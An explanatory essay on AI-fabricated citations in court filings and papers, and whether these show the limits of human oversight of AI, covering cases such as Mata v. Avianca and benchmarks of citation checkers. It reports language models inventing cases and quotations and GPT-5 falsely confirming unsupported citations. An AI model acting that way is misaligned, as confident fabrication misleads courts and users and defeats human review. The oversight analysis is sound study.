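# Unchecked AI citations as evidence about the limits of human oversight

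## What happened with AI citations, and what human oversight means

Since 2023, lawyers, people representing themselves in court, and academic researchers have submitted documents that cite sources which do not exist. The references came from chatbots and drafting tools built on large language models, which generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Looking up any one of these references would have exposed it, but the documents still reached judges, journal editors and readers. Courts have responded with warnings, fines and referrals to disciplinary bodies, and journals have retracted papers. These cases interest people outside law and publishing because in each one a person put their name to the software's output before submitting it, and many plans for the safe use of AI depend on a person in that position.

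### Why a language model cites sources that do not exist

A language model on its own has no catalogue of court decisions to consult. It is trained to predict how a given kind of writing usually continues, and legal writing cites cases in a rigid format: two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a reporter (the series in which a court's decisions appear), a page, a court and a year. A model can fill in that format with plausible names and numbers whether or not they match a real decision. In the Straits Times article *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris who tracks such errors in court, says that models can easily imitate legal citations because they all follow one template, and that lawyers can only tell whether a citation is real by checking it, since no lawyer knows every past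 case.

The format explains why an invented citation looks right, but not why the model doesn't leave a gap when it has nothing reliable to put there. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) draws on an account by Kalai and colleagues, who trace the habit to training and evaluation that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so any chance of being right makes a guess score better on average than a blank. If the test instead deducted nine points for a wrong answer, guessing would score better only when the chance of being right exceeded 90%. Legal research is much more like the second test, because a blank means the lawyer has to search again, while a wrong authority may end up in a filing.

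Demir measured the tendency with questions in which a model must pick which of five holdings (legal rulings) a court cited a case for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with one from another case and offered "none of these" as a sixth choice. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the rates may not apply to the strongest systems.

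Connecting a model to a real legal database reduces hallucinations (false content in the model's output), but by less than some vendors have claimed. Demir cites an evaluation of commercial research tools that search such a database before answering. Some were sold as free of hallucinations, but the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

How often current models invent references depends on the model and the task. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake, and found that recent models rarely invent citations, though some still do. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, found a more persistent problem in legal drafting. They gave about 100 prompts to eight generations of the models behind the free version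 of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The rate of false citations fell sharply after GPT-3.5 but then stopped falling steadily. GPT-5.1's rate was 6.57%, worse than some older models. At that rate, a brief with twenty citations would contain more than one false one on average. The two results are compatible, since Queen and Zou used newer models and a different task, and the best systems may improve while many people still draft with weaker ones.

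### Mata v. Avianca

The first such case to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists a few earlier incidents, including one in Brazil and one in Western Australia.

The claimant's lawyers needed precedents to resist the airline's motion to dismiss. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and they used ChatGPT. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a federal appeals court ruling. When opposing counsel and then the court challenged the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had generated those too, and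 they contained more false citations.

On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion. He found bad faith, and gave weight to both the original filing and the false statements that followed the challenge to it. The original filing matters more for oversight because it went out without anyone having read the cases it cited, whereas the lawyers' later conduct is a question of honesty.

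### What the court records count

Charlotin began the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really an issue in the courts. He includes a decision when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation alone is not enough, but he does include some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, which he calls a judgment call. The list covers false quotations and misstated law as well as invented cases. It leaves out false citations that no court has discussed, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

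The list has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated 712 decisions worldwide at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin's own page listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Demir, writing in October, found 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. The latest count, in Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), was 2,334 on 23 November.

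The pace slowed during 2026, however. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and he does not regard hallucinations as a major problem for the courts. Some of the decline may be due to cases being entered late. Demir's figures imply 939 decisions from before 2026, over 200 more than Bloomberg Government reported at the end of 2025, which suggests that Charlotin kept finding older decisions for months afterwards. He will probably find more for the recent quarters too. Even so, the daily rate in the fourth quarter was about half that of the third, a large gap for late additions to fill.

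Most entries in Charlotin's database involve people without a lawyer. In the United States, which has most of the entries, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported that about 60% involved self-represented litigants and 40% attorneys as of early June. Fifty consecutive entries from the first half of December 2025, from several countries, include 31 for self-represented litigants, 18 for lawyers (one case appears twice) and one for a judge, whose tribunal denied that AI was involved. Sixteen of the fifty ended with a warning, so an entry does not necessarily mean that someone was sanctioned.

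This split matters for any conclusion about oversight. People who represent themselves may not know that a chatbot can invent a precedent, may have no access to a commercial legal database, and have no professional training in checking citations. Their errors are evidence about access to justice and about chatbots. Only the entries for lawyers, and the few for judges, are evidence about how trained professionals handle AI output, and their number is much smaller than the headline total.

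On 18 February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited Charlotin's figure of 239 US cases of hallucination by lawyers in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a ruling on a lawyer's own unverified brief. The number has risen considerably since. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025, 361 from 2026 and one undated. Vaquill counted every entry whose description contained the word "lawyer". This method includes government lawyers and may differ from the one behind the court's figure. Still, 587 is 39% of the 1,492 US entries, close to the UNC Law Library's split.

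Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, also failed to verify AI output before issuing error-riddled rulings in 2025.

Researchers, the other trained group, have published unchecked AI citations on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*, a Columbia University team found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers indexed in PubMed, a database of medical research, in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. These researchers are professionals too, and they had the means to look up a reference.

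### What counts as human oversight

Human oversight is any arrangement that relies on a person to notice an AI system's errors and correct or stop them. One example is a driver who watches the road while software steers, ready to take the wheel. The software steers without the driver approving each movement, and the safeguard works only if the driver notices trouble in time.

Human in the loop is a stricter form of oversight, in which a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. When software drafts replies to patients' messages and a doctor has to approve each one before the clinic sends it, the doctor is in the loop. So is a lawyer who signs a brief that a chatbot wrote, since the brief can't reach the court without the signature. Straight Arrow News reports that the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on AI called for human oversight and fact-checking,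 and that the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, wants a lawyer to have personally "read and verified" every citation in a filing. On paper, this is strong human oversight, because one named professional is responsible for one document.

The errors come in two main kinds. A fabricated citation refers to a case, paper or report that does not exist. A misdescribed source is real, but the document misquotes it or cites it for a claim it does not support. *Mata* had both, as a single filing often does. Demir notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters on Charlotin's list involve a real authority cited for a claim it does not support. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's remark that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

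Each kind of error needs its own check. An existence check means looking up whether the cited source exists. A support check means reading the source to see whether it says what the document cites it for. Liu and colleagues sort the legal errors into five types, which need much the same two checks. A database lookup is enough to find a case that does not exist or a case name attached to the wrong citation. Finding a wrong page reference, an altered quotation or a misrepresented ruling requires access to the opinion.

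Even checking that a cited case exists takes a little care. The UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, have occasionally linked an invented case to the real one at the same volume and page. A working link therefore doesn't prove that the cited case exists, so a lawyer also has to compare the case names.

A check can also go wrong in two ways. It is omitted when nobody carries out a review that somebody should have, and it fails when somebody carries out the review but misses the error. The Straits Times reports a Louisiana case from May 2026 in which a successful check was followed by an omitted one. By the lawyer's account, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft of his brief. The lawyer then asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct the errors, and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found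 seven quotations that were either missing from the rulings cited or misrepresented. If the lawyer had read the new version against the rulings and still missed the errors, the check would have failed, which would point to a different weakness.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to signs that it is wrong. It could in principle cause both kinds of lapse, because a person who trusts the tool may see no reason to check its output, or may check it and explain away what they find.

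Scalable oversight is research on methods that let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. It usually concerns output that a human reviewer could not assess unaided, such as a very long proof or a large body of code. A lawyer, by contrast, can catch an invented case by looking it up. Lawyers are trained to do this, and since June 2023 courts had been publicly punishing those who didn't. What does it show about human oversight that people trained to check citations failed to do so?

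## The argument from unchecked citations to the limits of oversight

Some commentators argue that we shouldn't rely on human review to make AI safe, because review failed where errors were easiest to find. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* makes a mild version of this argument. It treats the court filings as a sign that people trust AI's answers instead of checking them, and its experts expect the stakes to rise as professionals use AI for more of their work. The full argument has five premises, and the last follows from the other four.

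1. The errors were easy to check.
2. The people responsible were trained to check and had strong reasons to do it.
3. They often did not catch the errors.
4. More capable AI systems will make errors that are harder to check, in settings where the reviewers are no better placed than the lawyers were.
5. So human review will protect less well in those settings.

Premise 1 is truer of some errors than of others. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates errors that appear in the text, such as an invented case or a misstated ruling, from omissions, such as a binding precedent that the tool never found. A lawyer can check for the first kind by comparing the text with the record. Nothing in a brief points to a missing precedent, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to save. According to premise 4, more capable systems will make errors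 that are hard to check in this way, and lawyers who use AI already face some of them.

The word "often" in premise 3 also needs care, because errors that reviewers catch usually don't appear in court records. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Partner at a Big Firm … Received Memos with Fake Case Cites*, the law professor Eugene Volokh passes on a message from a colleague, Dennis Crouch, about a partner who had received memos with fake citations from at least two associates and evidently knew the citations were fake. The story is second-hand, but it describes a successful review that no database of court decisions would include.

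Premise 4 makes one claim about errors and another about reviewers. On the errors, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues, who find that human oversight is hardest to scale when a task is easy to do but hard to verify. It also cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who find it somewhat circular to ask people to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance.

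An optimist might say that reviewers will adapt, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) reply in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an AI agent (a system that carries out a many-step task with little direction) takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. This is good evidence that the reviewer's task has become harder, but it doesn't show that training and better tools won't help, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend both.

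### Three conclusions of different strength

Premise 5 leaves open how much protection review will lose, and people have drawn very different conclusions from it.

The strongest conclusion drawn from unchecked citations is that human review is worthless. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, takes this view, which is the contributor's and not the Commission's. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a bankruptcy motion that cited invented authority. The contributor calls this "the proof" that human oversight doesn't work, and declares any framework that depends on people catching errors "finished". If lawyers of that standing can't catch a confident machine's mistakes, the contributor argues, "no review process built on human cognition can".

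One filing can refute the claim that expert reviewers always catch errors, but it can't show that no review process ever will. The Louisiana law clerk who found fabricated quotations in a chatbot's first draft did what the contributor thinks people cannot do. The post also argues that a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift is working too fast to really review them. That may be true, but Sullivan & Cromwell's motion is a poor example of the problem, since a lawyer can look up every citation in a motion before signing.

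Others come close to this position. Luminance's *Human-in-the-Loop Won't Save You* tells the legal industry to stop relying on human oversight as a safety net and to demand better systems, and Luminance sells such systems. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, made a similar point in August 2023, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Doctorow said that the job of reviewing every machine decision and approving the correct ones "inevitably becomes" a job of pressing the button, assuming that the machine is usually right. His later essay in Pluralistic (2024) shows that he has in mind firms that replace workers with AI and hire fewer, cheaper people to watch it. He is objecting to a badly designed job, which doesn't rule out better-designed ones.

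A more moderate conclusion is that review is weaker than rules assume. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, draws this conclusion directly from the citation cases, which he thinks show that judging content "fails even when it is performed by qualified people". In one of his examples, neither the lawyer nor the trial judge caught the non-existent cases cited in a filing, and the judge relied on them in an order that an appeals court later vacated.

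Naito's explanation is workload. Let V be the number of documents that need review, L the reviewer time each one takes, and C the reviewer time available. Careful review of everything is possible only if V × L ≤ C. When AI makes documents easier to produce, V × L can grow exponentially while institutions add reviewers slowly. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays fixed, doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore wants institutions to limit the number of documents they take in, and he keeps human review as the point where someone accepts responsibility.

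Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it only partly fits his own example. It describes courts, patent offices and journals, where anyone may submit. But a lawyer who signs a brief decides how many citations it contains and can cut any there is no time to read. Overload may explain why a judge missed an invented case, but it is a weaker explanation of why the lawyer filed it.

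Several others hold the moderate view on different grounds. Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, calls human review "sensible in principle, but often inadequate in practice", and points out that nobody knows how often, before AI, lawyers cited cases they hadn't fully read. Without that baseline, the filings can't show that AI has made lawyers less careful. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt concludes that human oversight and monitoring are not enough on their own, because highly capable agents will be costly to monitor at superhuman speed and scale. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns of an illusion of control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. The citation cases don't illustrate that danger well, because the lawyers could stop each filing until they submitted it.

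The most limited conclusion is that review fails unless something ensures that it happens. In a post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the writer says of *Mata* that the human reviewer "was the safeguard that failed". The writer says a reviewer needs time and incentive to do the work, access to the system's sources or reasoning, authority and willingness to override it, and a manageable number of decisions, but doesn't see this as an argument against human oversight. I, Cringely's *How GenAI is not yet ready for law* (2026) proposes a mechanical remedy, which is to extract every authority from a brief and compare it with the record before filing. The author appears to offer a service that does this.

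Two groups of AI researchers take a similar position without relying on the court cases. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation to argue that approving a machine's work for long periods wears down the attention and skill that the work requires. Their remedies include asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers notice. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could.

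### Those who see only neglect

Many lawyers reject the inference. They see an old duty that someone neglected, and they ask for more review. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* discusses *LeTennier*, an appeal whose papers contained 23 fake citations, and concludes that the case is less about emerging technology than about the "old-fashioned notion" that attorneys must validate what they file. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* quotes a court that thought it "should be obvious" that a lawyer must scrupulously review AI work. ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations* emphasizes partners who don't supervise junior colleagues. On this account, oversight was missing rather than defeated by AI.

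The best evidence for this view is a case that involved no AI error. Above the Law's *It's not an AI hallucination, it's lazy editing of a human paralegal* (2026) describes a brief whose citations a paralegal ruined during editing. Geoffrey Mott, the attorney who signed the brief, had reviewed only the first draft. The article calls this "a human failure to check their work".

The case is a good reason to doubt that AI created the problem, but it gives little reason to think the problem will stay in the past. A lawyer who doesn't reread a paralegal's draft may not reread an AI's either. If lawyers have always skipped checks, premise 5 could still be true, and AI would give them more drafts to leave unchecked.

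### Two lawyers and one false citation

A hypothetical pair of cases makes the disagreement easier to settle. Two lawyers, Hart and Lowe, file briefs that cite the same invented ruling. Hart took it from a chatbot and never looked it up. Lowe searched a legal database, found what seemed to be the opinion, read it, and concluded that it supported her argument. Lowe's case is plausible. According to UNC Law Library, the text of an invented case appeared in two legal databases in 2023, until the publishers replaced it with an image and added disclaimers.

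The citation misleads the court equally in both briefs, and a count of false citations would include both, but the two lawyers are evidence of different things. Hart didn't check the citation, which shows that an oversight arrangement can't assume lawyers will look. It doesn't show what Hart would have found, and a search would probably have exposed the case within minutes. The remedy is to make lawyers search, for example by requiring them to attach a copy of each opinion they cite.

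Lowe checked, but the check failed. Telling her to be more careful would achieve little, since she was careful. Protecting the court from her mistake requires changing what she sees when she checks, for example by removing the false text from the database. Her case is evidence about the limits of conscientious reviewers, and it supports the view that review is weaker than rules assume. Hart's case supports the view that review fails unless something makes people do it. Showing that review is worthless would require many careful reviewers like Lowe who failed with every kind of check available to them.

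Commentators on the Sullivan & Cromwell motion disagree about why its errors weren't caught. *Don't Outsource Your Understanding* (2026) says that the firm's lawyer did not check the citations, and that the pattern in such cases is "the same every time". The writer at Second Order describes a trained, experienced lawyer who read the document but missed detectable errors because the fluent prose and correctly formatted citations raised no suspicion.

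These accounts are closer than they seem. A lawyer who read the motion, however attentively, but didn't look up its citations still omitted the check of whether they exist, and Second Order explains why the lawyer saw no need for that check.

A partial review is harder to classify. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* describes a brief with 19 citations, of which 18 are real. A lawyer who looks up the first several and finds them accurate may trust the rest and never check the false one. The lawyer has reviewed the brief and missed an error, but it makes more sense to judge by the citation and count this as another omitted check, because the same method would have caught the error if the lawyer had kept going.

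### From the easier case to the harder one

The argument moves from an easier task to a harder one. If a trained lawyer doesn't catch an error that takes minutes to look up, an engineer seems unlikely to catch one that takes a week to find. This reasoning works when the cause of the first failure is also present in the harder task, as it is for a weightlifter who fails to lift 50 kilograms and then tries 100. It doesn't work for a student who skips an easy homework exercise out of boredom, because that student may do well on a difficult one.

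To catch an error, a reviewer has to examine the item that contains it and then recognise the error. The catch rate, the share of errors a reviewer finds, therefore depends on both steps, and the argument could fail if reviewers examine more of the material when the task is harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers look up half of their citations and recognise 98% of the false ones they look up, so they catch 49%. On a harder task, they recognise only 60% of the errors they examine. If they still examine half of the material, they catch 30%. If they take the harder task more seriously and examine 90% of it, they catch 54%, slightly more than before.

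Whether the lesson carries over therefore depends on why people didn't look. One possible reason is specific to easy tasks like checking citations. Above the Law's *Has AI managed to make lawyers even dumber* (2025) suggests that AI drafts so quickly that checking citations comes to feel like a tedious obstacle, which lawyers do badly or hand to another bot. If lawyers skip the check because it seems trivial, a reviewer whose task is obviously difficult and important may behave differently. An organisation is also more likely to give such a task to a dedicated person with time set aside for it, whereas at a law firm perhaps nobody feels that looking up case names is their job.

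Other reasons for skipping checks would still apply, and some would get stronger. A harder check takes longer, which gives a busy reviewer more reason to skip it. Second Order points out that an hour a partner spends rereading a draft uses up much of what the AI saved. Better AI could also make reviewers less vigilant. Naito notes that mistakes become rarer as a system improves, and human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets.

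People are also less likely to recognise an error in harder material. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies in which people who examined a record of an AI agent's steps missed "small but impactful errors". Because these people did check, their failures are better evidence for premise 4 than cases of lawyers who never checked their citations.

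The volume of AI output could produce the same result even if the errors stayed easy to catch. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contrasts AI labour, which grows with computing power, with oversight, which depends on a limited supply of people. Bodkin and colleagues expect AI output to become too plentiful for human reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They cite an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says that he barely looks at raw code any more. Researchers in his position may be able to understand the code if they read it, so Bodkin and colleagues worry first that people will skip more and more checks.

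## How easy the errors were to check

The argument from the court filings begins with the claim that their errors were easy to check. This is clearly true of *Varghese*, the appeals court ruling that ChatGPT invented in *Mata*, because the citation's volume and page led to a different case. But courts use "hallucination" for several kinds of error, and some take far more work to find than an invented case.

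### Five errors and the checks that find them

An invented case is the easiest error to find. The reader types the volume, reporter and page into a legal database and compares the name that comes up with the name in the brief. This check takes no legal skill, but it requires a good database. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight ChatGPT models in *Who Checks the Citations?* and also looked up 27,949 citations from federal appellate briefs in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about 10%, mostly because the briefs identified the case by a number that Westlaw or Lexis had assigned. A reader without a subscription to either service can't tell whether an unmatched case is invented or just missing from CourtListener.

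A false quotation from a real case passes that check. To find it, the reader has to open the opinion and search for the quoted words, allowing for the brackets and ellipses that mark a lawyer's changes. This takes no legal judgement, because the words are either in the opinion or not.

When a brief cites a real case for a claim the case doesn't support, there may be no quoted words to search for. The reader has to do a support check, which takes legal training. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, points out that two passages can discuss the same legal doctrine and still support different claims. An opinion may also include a dissent or remarks that the decision didn't depend on, neither of which binds later courts.

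Even trained readers sometimes disagree about whether a citation supports a claim. Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to judge 23 citations from court opinions and 23 from briefs, after altering some of them so that they no longer supported the claim. On average, the analysts gave the expected answer for 88% of the citations from opinions and 84% of those from briefs. One analyst gave it for only 70% of those from briefs.

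A case that is no longer good law can also pass the support check, because a brief can correctly describe an opinion that a later court has overruled. The reader can't discover this from the opinion and has to look the case up in a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and shows which of them criticise or overrule it. The lookup can be quicker than reading an opinion, at least for someone who pays for the service. Liu and colleagues note that the free collections don't show whether a case is still good law. The reader needs skill to know that this check is necessary and to work out whether the later ruling affects the point for which the brief cites the case.

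The hardest error to find is a bad argument with a sound citation. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives an example. Someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. It says yes and cites the rule that sets a 30-day limit for civil appeals. The rule is real and current, and 30 days is the usual limit, but another part of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who trusts the answer may give up on day 40, with 20 days left.

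Looking up the citation would not expose this error. The reader has to know or discover that an exception exists and see that it fits the facts. The same goes for a binding precedent that a research tool missed, which Williams counts as an omission. Sometimes there is also no agreed answer to check against. Taranukhin and Shwartz don't treat a losing argument as an error if the lawyer states the current law accurately, discloses contrary authority and presents any proposed change as an argument. Reviewing such an argument requires a judgment about the law, and two good lawyers may disagree.

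### The reply brief in *Fletcher v. Experian*

The Fifth Circuit's ruling of 18 February 2026 identifies each error in a real brief, so we can place them on this scale. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) found that the lawyer Heather Hersh had used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations of law or fact.

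Hersh's brief attributed 15 of the quotations to nine real cases, including four to one Supreme Court decision, *Fox v. Vice*. It cited a page of another Supreme Court case for the supposed line "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices". The sixteenth quotation supposedly came from the opposing party's brief.

Four of the five other misrepresentations concerned real cases. The brief cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as a decision that reversed a sanction, but the court in *Lewis* had affirmed one. It cited *Edwards v. General Motors* on sanctions that a judge imposes without notice or a hearing, a subject the opinion doesn't mention. In the other two cases, the judges couldn't find the point the brief cited them for. The fifth misrepresentation was about the record. According to the brief, nobody had ever served a formal motion for sanctions, but the opposing party had.

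Checking that the cited cases exist would have found none of the 21 errors, because 19 involved twelve real cases and the other two concerned documents in the lawsuit itself. Most were still easy to find. A search for the quoted words would have exposed the 15 quotations from cases, and anyone who read how *Lewis* ended would have seen that it was misdescribed. The other misdescribed cases would have taken longer to check, because a reader who finds no support on the cited page has to read the rest of the opinion to be sure there is none.

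Most of the errors in the brief were easy to check. Hersh told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and named several well-known databases. The judges checked the summaries of each cited case in the free databases that publish them, and found none of the false quotations. Their footnotes link to a free CourtListener page for each of the nine misquoted cases, so Hersh wouldn't have needed a subscription to find them. The court concluded that she had taken no steps to verify the brief's factual assertions and had failed to check it for accuracy.

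Hersh's brief attributed false quotations and statements of law to real cases. Elrod thinks the problem now often takes this form, instead of fake cases, which are easier to recognise. The court gave no count to support this, but it fits Demir's list, where a real authority doesn't support the claim in 933 matters (42%). The court had earlier declined to make lawyers certify that a person had checked any AI-written text. Based on a 2023 article by Jane Bambauer, it expects hallucinations to become harder to guard against as models grow more sophisticated.

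### What automated checkers find

Researchers have also tested how well AI models carry out these checks. The results are for software, not people, but they show which errors a fast reader with access to case law can still miss.

Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from federal appellate briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before they could have used ChatGPT, and the researchers inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 are statements by language models of what a case decided. The researchers checked these by hand against Westlaw and found 42 correct. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contain an error. Each AI system had to pick out the false passages in 390 of the excerpts. In the main test, the systems could search CourtListener and the web, taking at most 30 steps per excerpt.

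The researchers rank the systems by F1, a score that combines recall (the catch rate) and precision (the share of a system's flags that point to real errors). A system that flagged every citation would have perfect recall but poor precision. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), a kind of average that stays low if either figure is low.

The best F1 was 68.8%, from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the model Opus 4.8. Its precision was 76.1% and its recall was 62.8%. GPT-5 caught more errors, with a recall of 84.4%, but its precision was only 40.8%, which gave it an F1 of 55.0%. In a document with ten errors, Claude Code would on average catch about six and raise two false alarms, while GPT-5 would catch about eight and raise twelve. A person would have to look into each false alarm.

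The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Inserted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name on another case's citation | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented content is the hardest error to detect, although five of the six systems were worst at detecting wrong page numbers. Wrong page numbers were hard to detect largely because free copies of opinions often lack the printed page numbers that lawyers can see on Westlaw. When page numbers are excluded, misrepresented content was the hardest error for four of the six systems, including both in the table.

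More than a third of the GPT-5 misses that the researchers analysed occurred because the system reached its step limit before it had verified the citation. These misses resulted from an omitted check rather than from the difficulty of checking.

The inserted errors also differ from those in real filings. The researchers invented cases by citing law reporters that don't exist. Those citations are easier to spot than one like *Varghese*, which has a real reporter and plausible numbers. They altered quotations by swapping one or two words for synonyms. A person reading the brief would hardly notice such a change, but a word search finds it as easily as it finds a sentence that a chatbot made up.

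The researchers' test of eight ChatGPT models measures only the errors that are easiest to find. It counts a citation as false if the case doesn't exist or its name doesn't match the volume and page, so it leaves out misquoted and misdescribed cases. The rate of false citations fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, and later rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

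Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous. Later courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, but the typical case in documents from one version of GPT-4o 105 times. A lawyer may know from memory that a landmark case is real, but will have to look up an obscure one.

Verma tested only whether models could tell if a cited page supported the claim, and gave them the page's text so that they didn't have to search for anything. The test covered 14 model configurations and citations from court opinions and briefs. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models noticed 93% to 100% of the time. When the replacement was another case that the same court opinion cited, they noticed 74% to 93% of the time. When Verma kept the right case and changed only the page number, they noticed 37% to 61% of the changes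 in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

In one example, a court had quoted an earlier case on the need to read statements in context, and the altered citation pointed to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a sentence that wasn't on the page. For about two-thirds of the changed pages it missed, GPT-5 wrongly claimed that the page stated or directly supported the point. So a lawyer who asks a chatbot to check whether a citation supports a point could get a confident but false confirmation. When Verma told the models to look for the quoted words on the page, they caught more errors but also rejected more valid citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 36% of the valid citations in court opinions, up from 12%.

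Verma's hardest test, which cites the wrong page of the right opinion, is only a stand-in for misrepresentation. The supporting passage is a few pages away, so a lawyer who read the whole opinion would probably treat the wrong page as a slip. Verma doesn't claim that the altered citations mirror the errors AI makes when it drafts, and didn't compare the models with lawyers on the same task. The results show that models can recognise the topic of a page much more easily than they can confirm what is on it.

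### What the checks cost in time

Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. Checking that they all exist takes an hour at 2 minutes each. Checking that they all support the brief takes 7.5 hours at 15 minutes each, and a lawyer may weigh that time against the risk of a sanction.

The 15 minutes is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that experts would need 125 to 250 hours to review 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of a legal claim and its source, which comes to 2.5 to 10 minutes a pair. Their estimate is for narrow subjects such as appeal deadlines, with the sources collected in advance, whereas the lawyer in this example has to find the relevant passage in 30 separate opinions. Even at 10 minutes an opinion, the support check would take 5 hours.

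Searching for quotations falls in between. Hersh's brief attributed 15 quotations to real cases. At 4 minutes each, she could have checked them all in an hour.

Thirty citations is also a small number for an appeal. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. At the same rates, 1,000 existence checks would take 33 hours and 1,000 support checks would take 250 hours, though a lawyer would save some time if the brief cited the same case repeatedly.

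### Where the premise holds

Premise 1 holds for invented cases and false quotations. Anyone who has the text can check either one conclusively without legal training, and lawyers can get the text.

The premise that the errors were easy to check holds only in a weaker sense when a cited case is real but doesn't support the claim. Lawyers routinely make this check, and the opinion usually settles the matter, but reading it takes many times longer than looking up the citation and leaves some room for disagreement. A lawyer who uses a citator can easily find that a case is outdated, but this is much harder for someone representing themselves. The premise fails for bad arguments with sound citations, because looking up the citations doesn't reveal the flaw.

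This limits which filings can support the argument. If a lawyer left an invented case or a made-up quotation in a brief, an easy check would have caught it. If the only error is a misdescribed case, the lawyer may have skipped hours of reading, or may have read the opinion and misjudged it. Demir's 933 matters include misdescribed cases, but a single filing often contains several kinds of error, so the total doesn't show how many of those lawyers could have found a mistake in minutes.

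## How strong the training and incentives were

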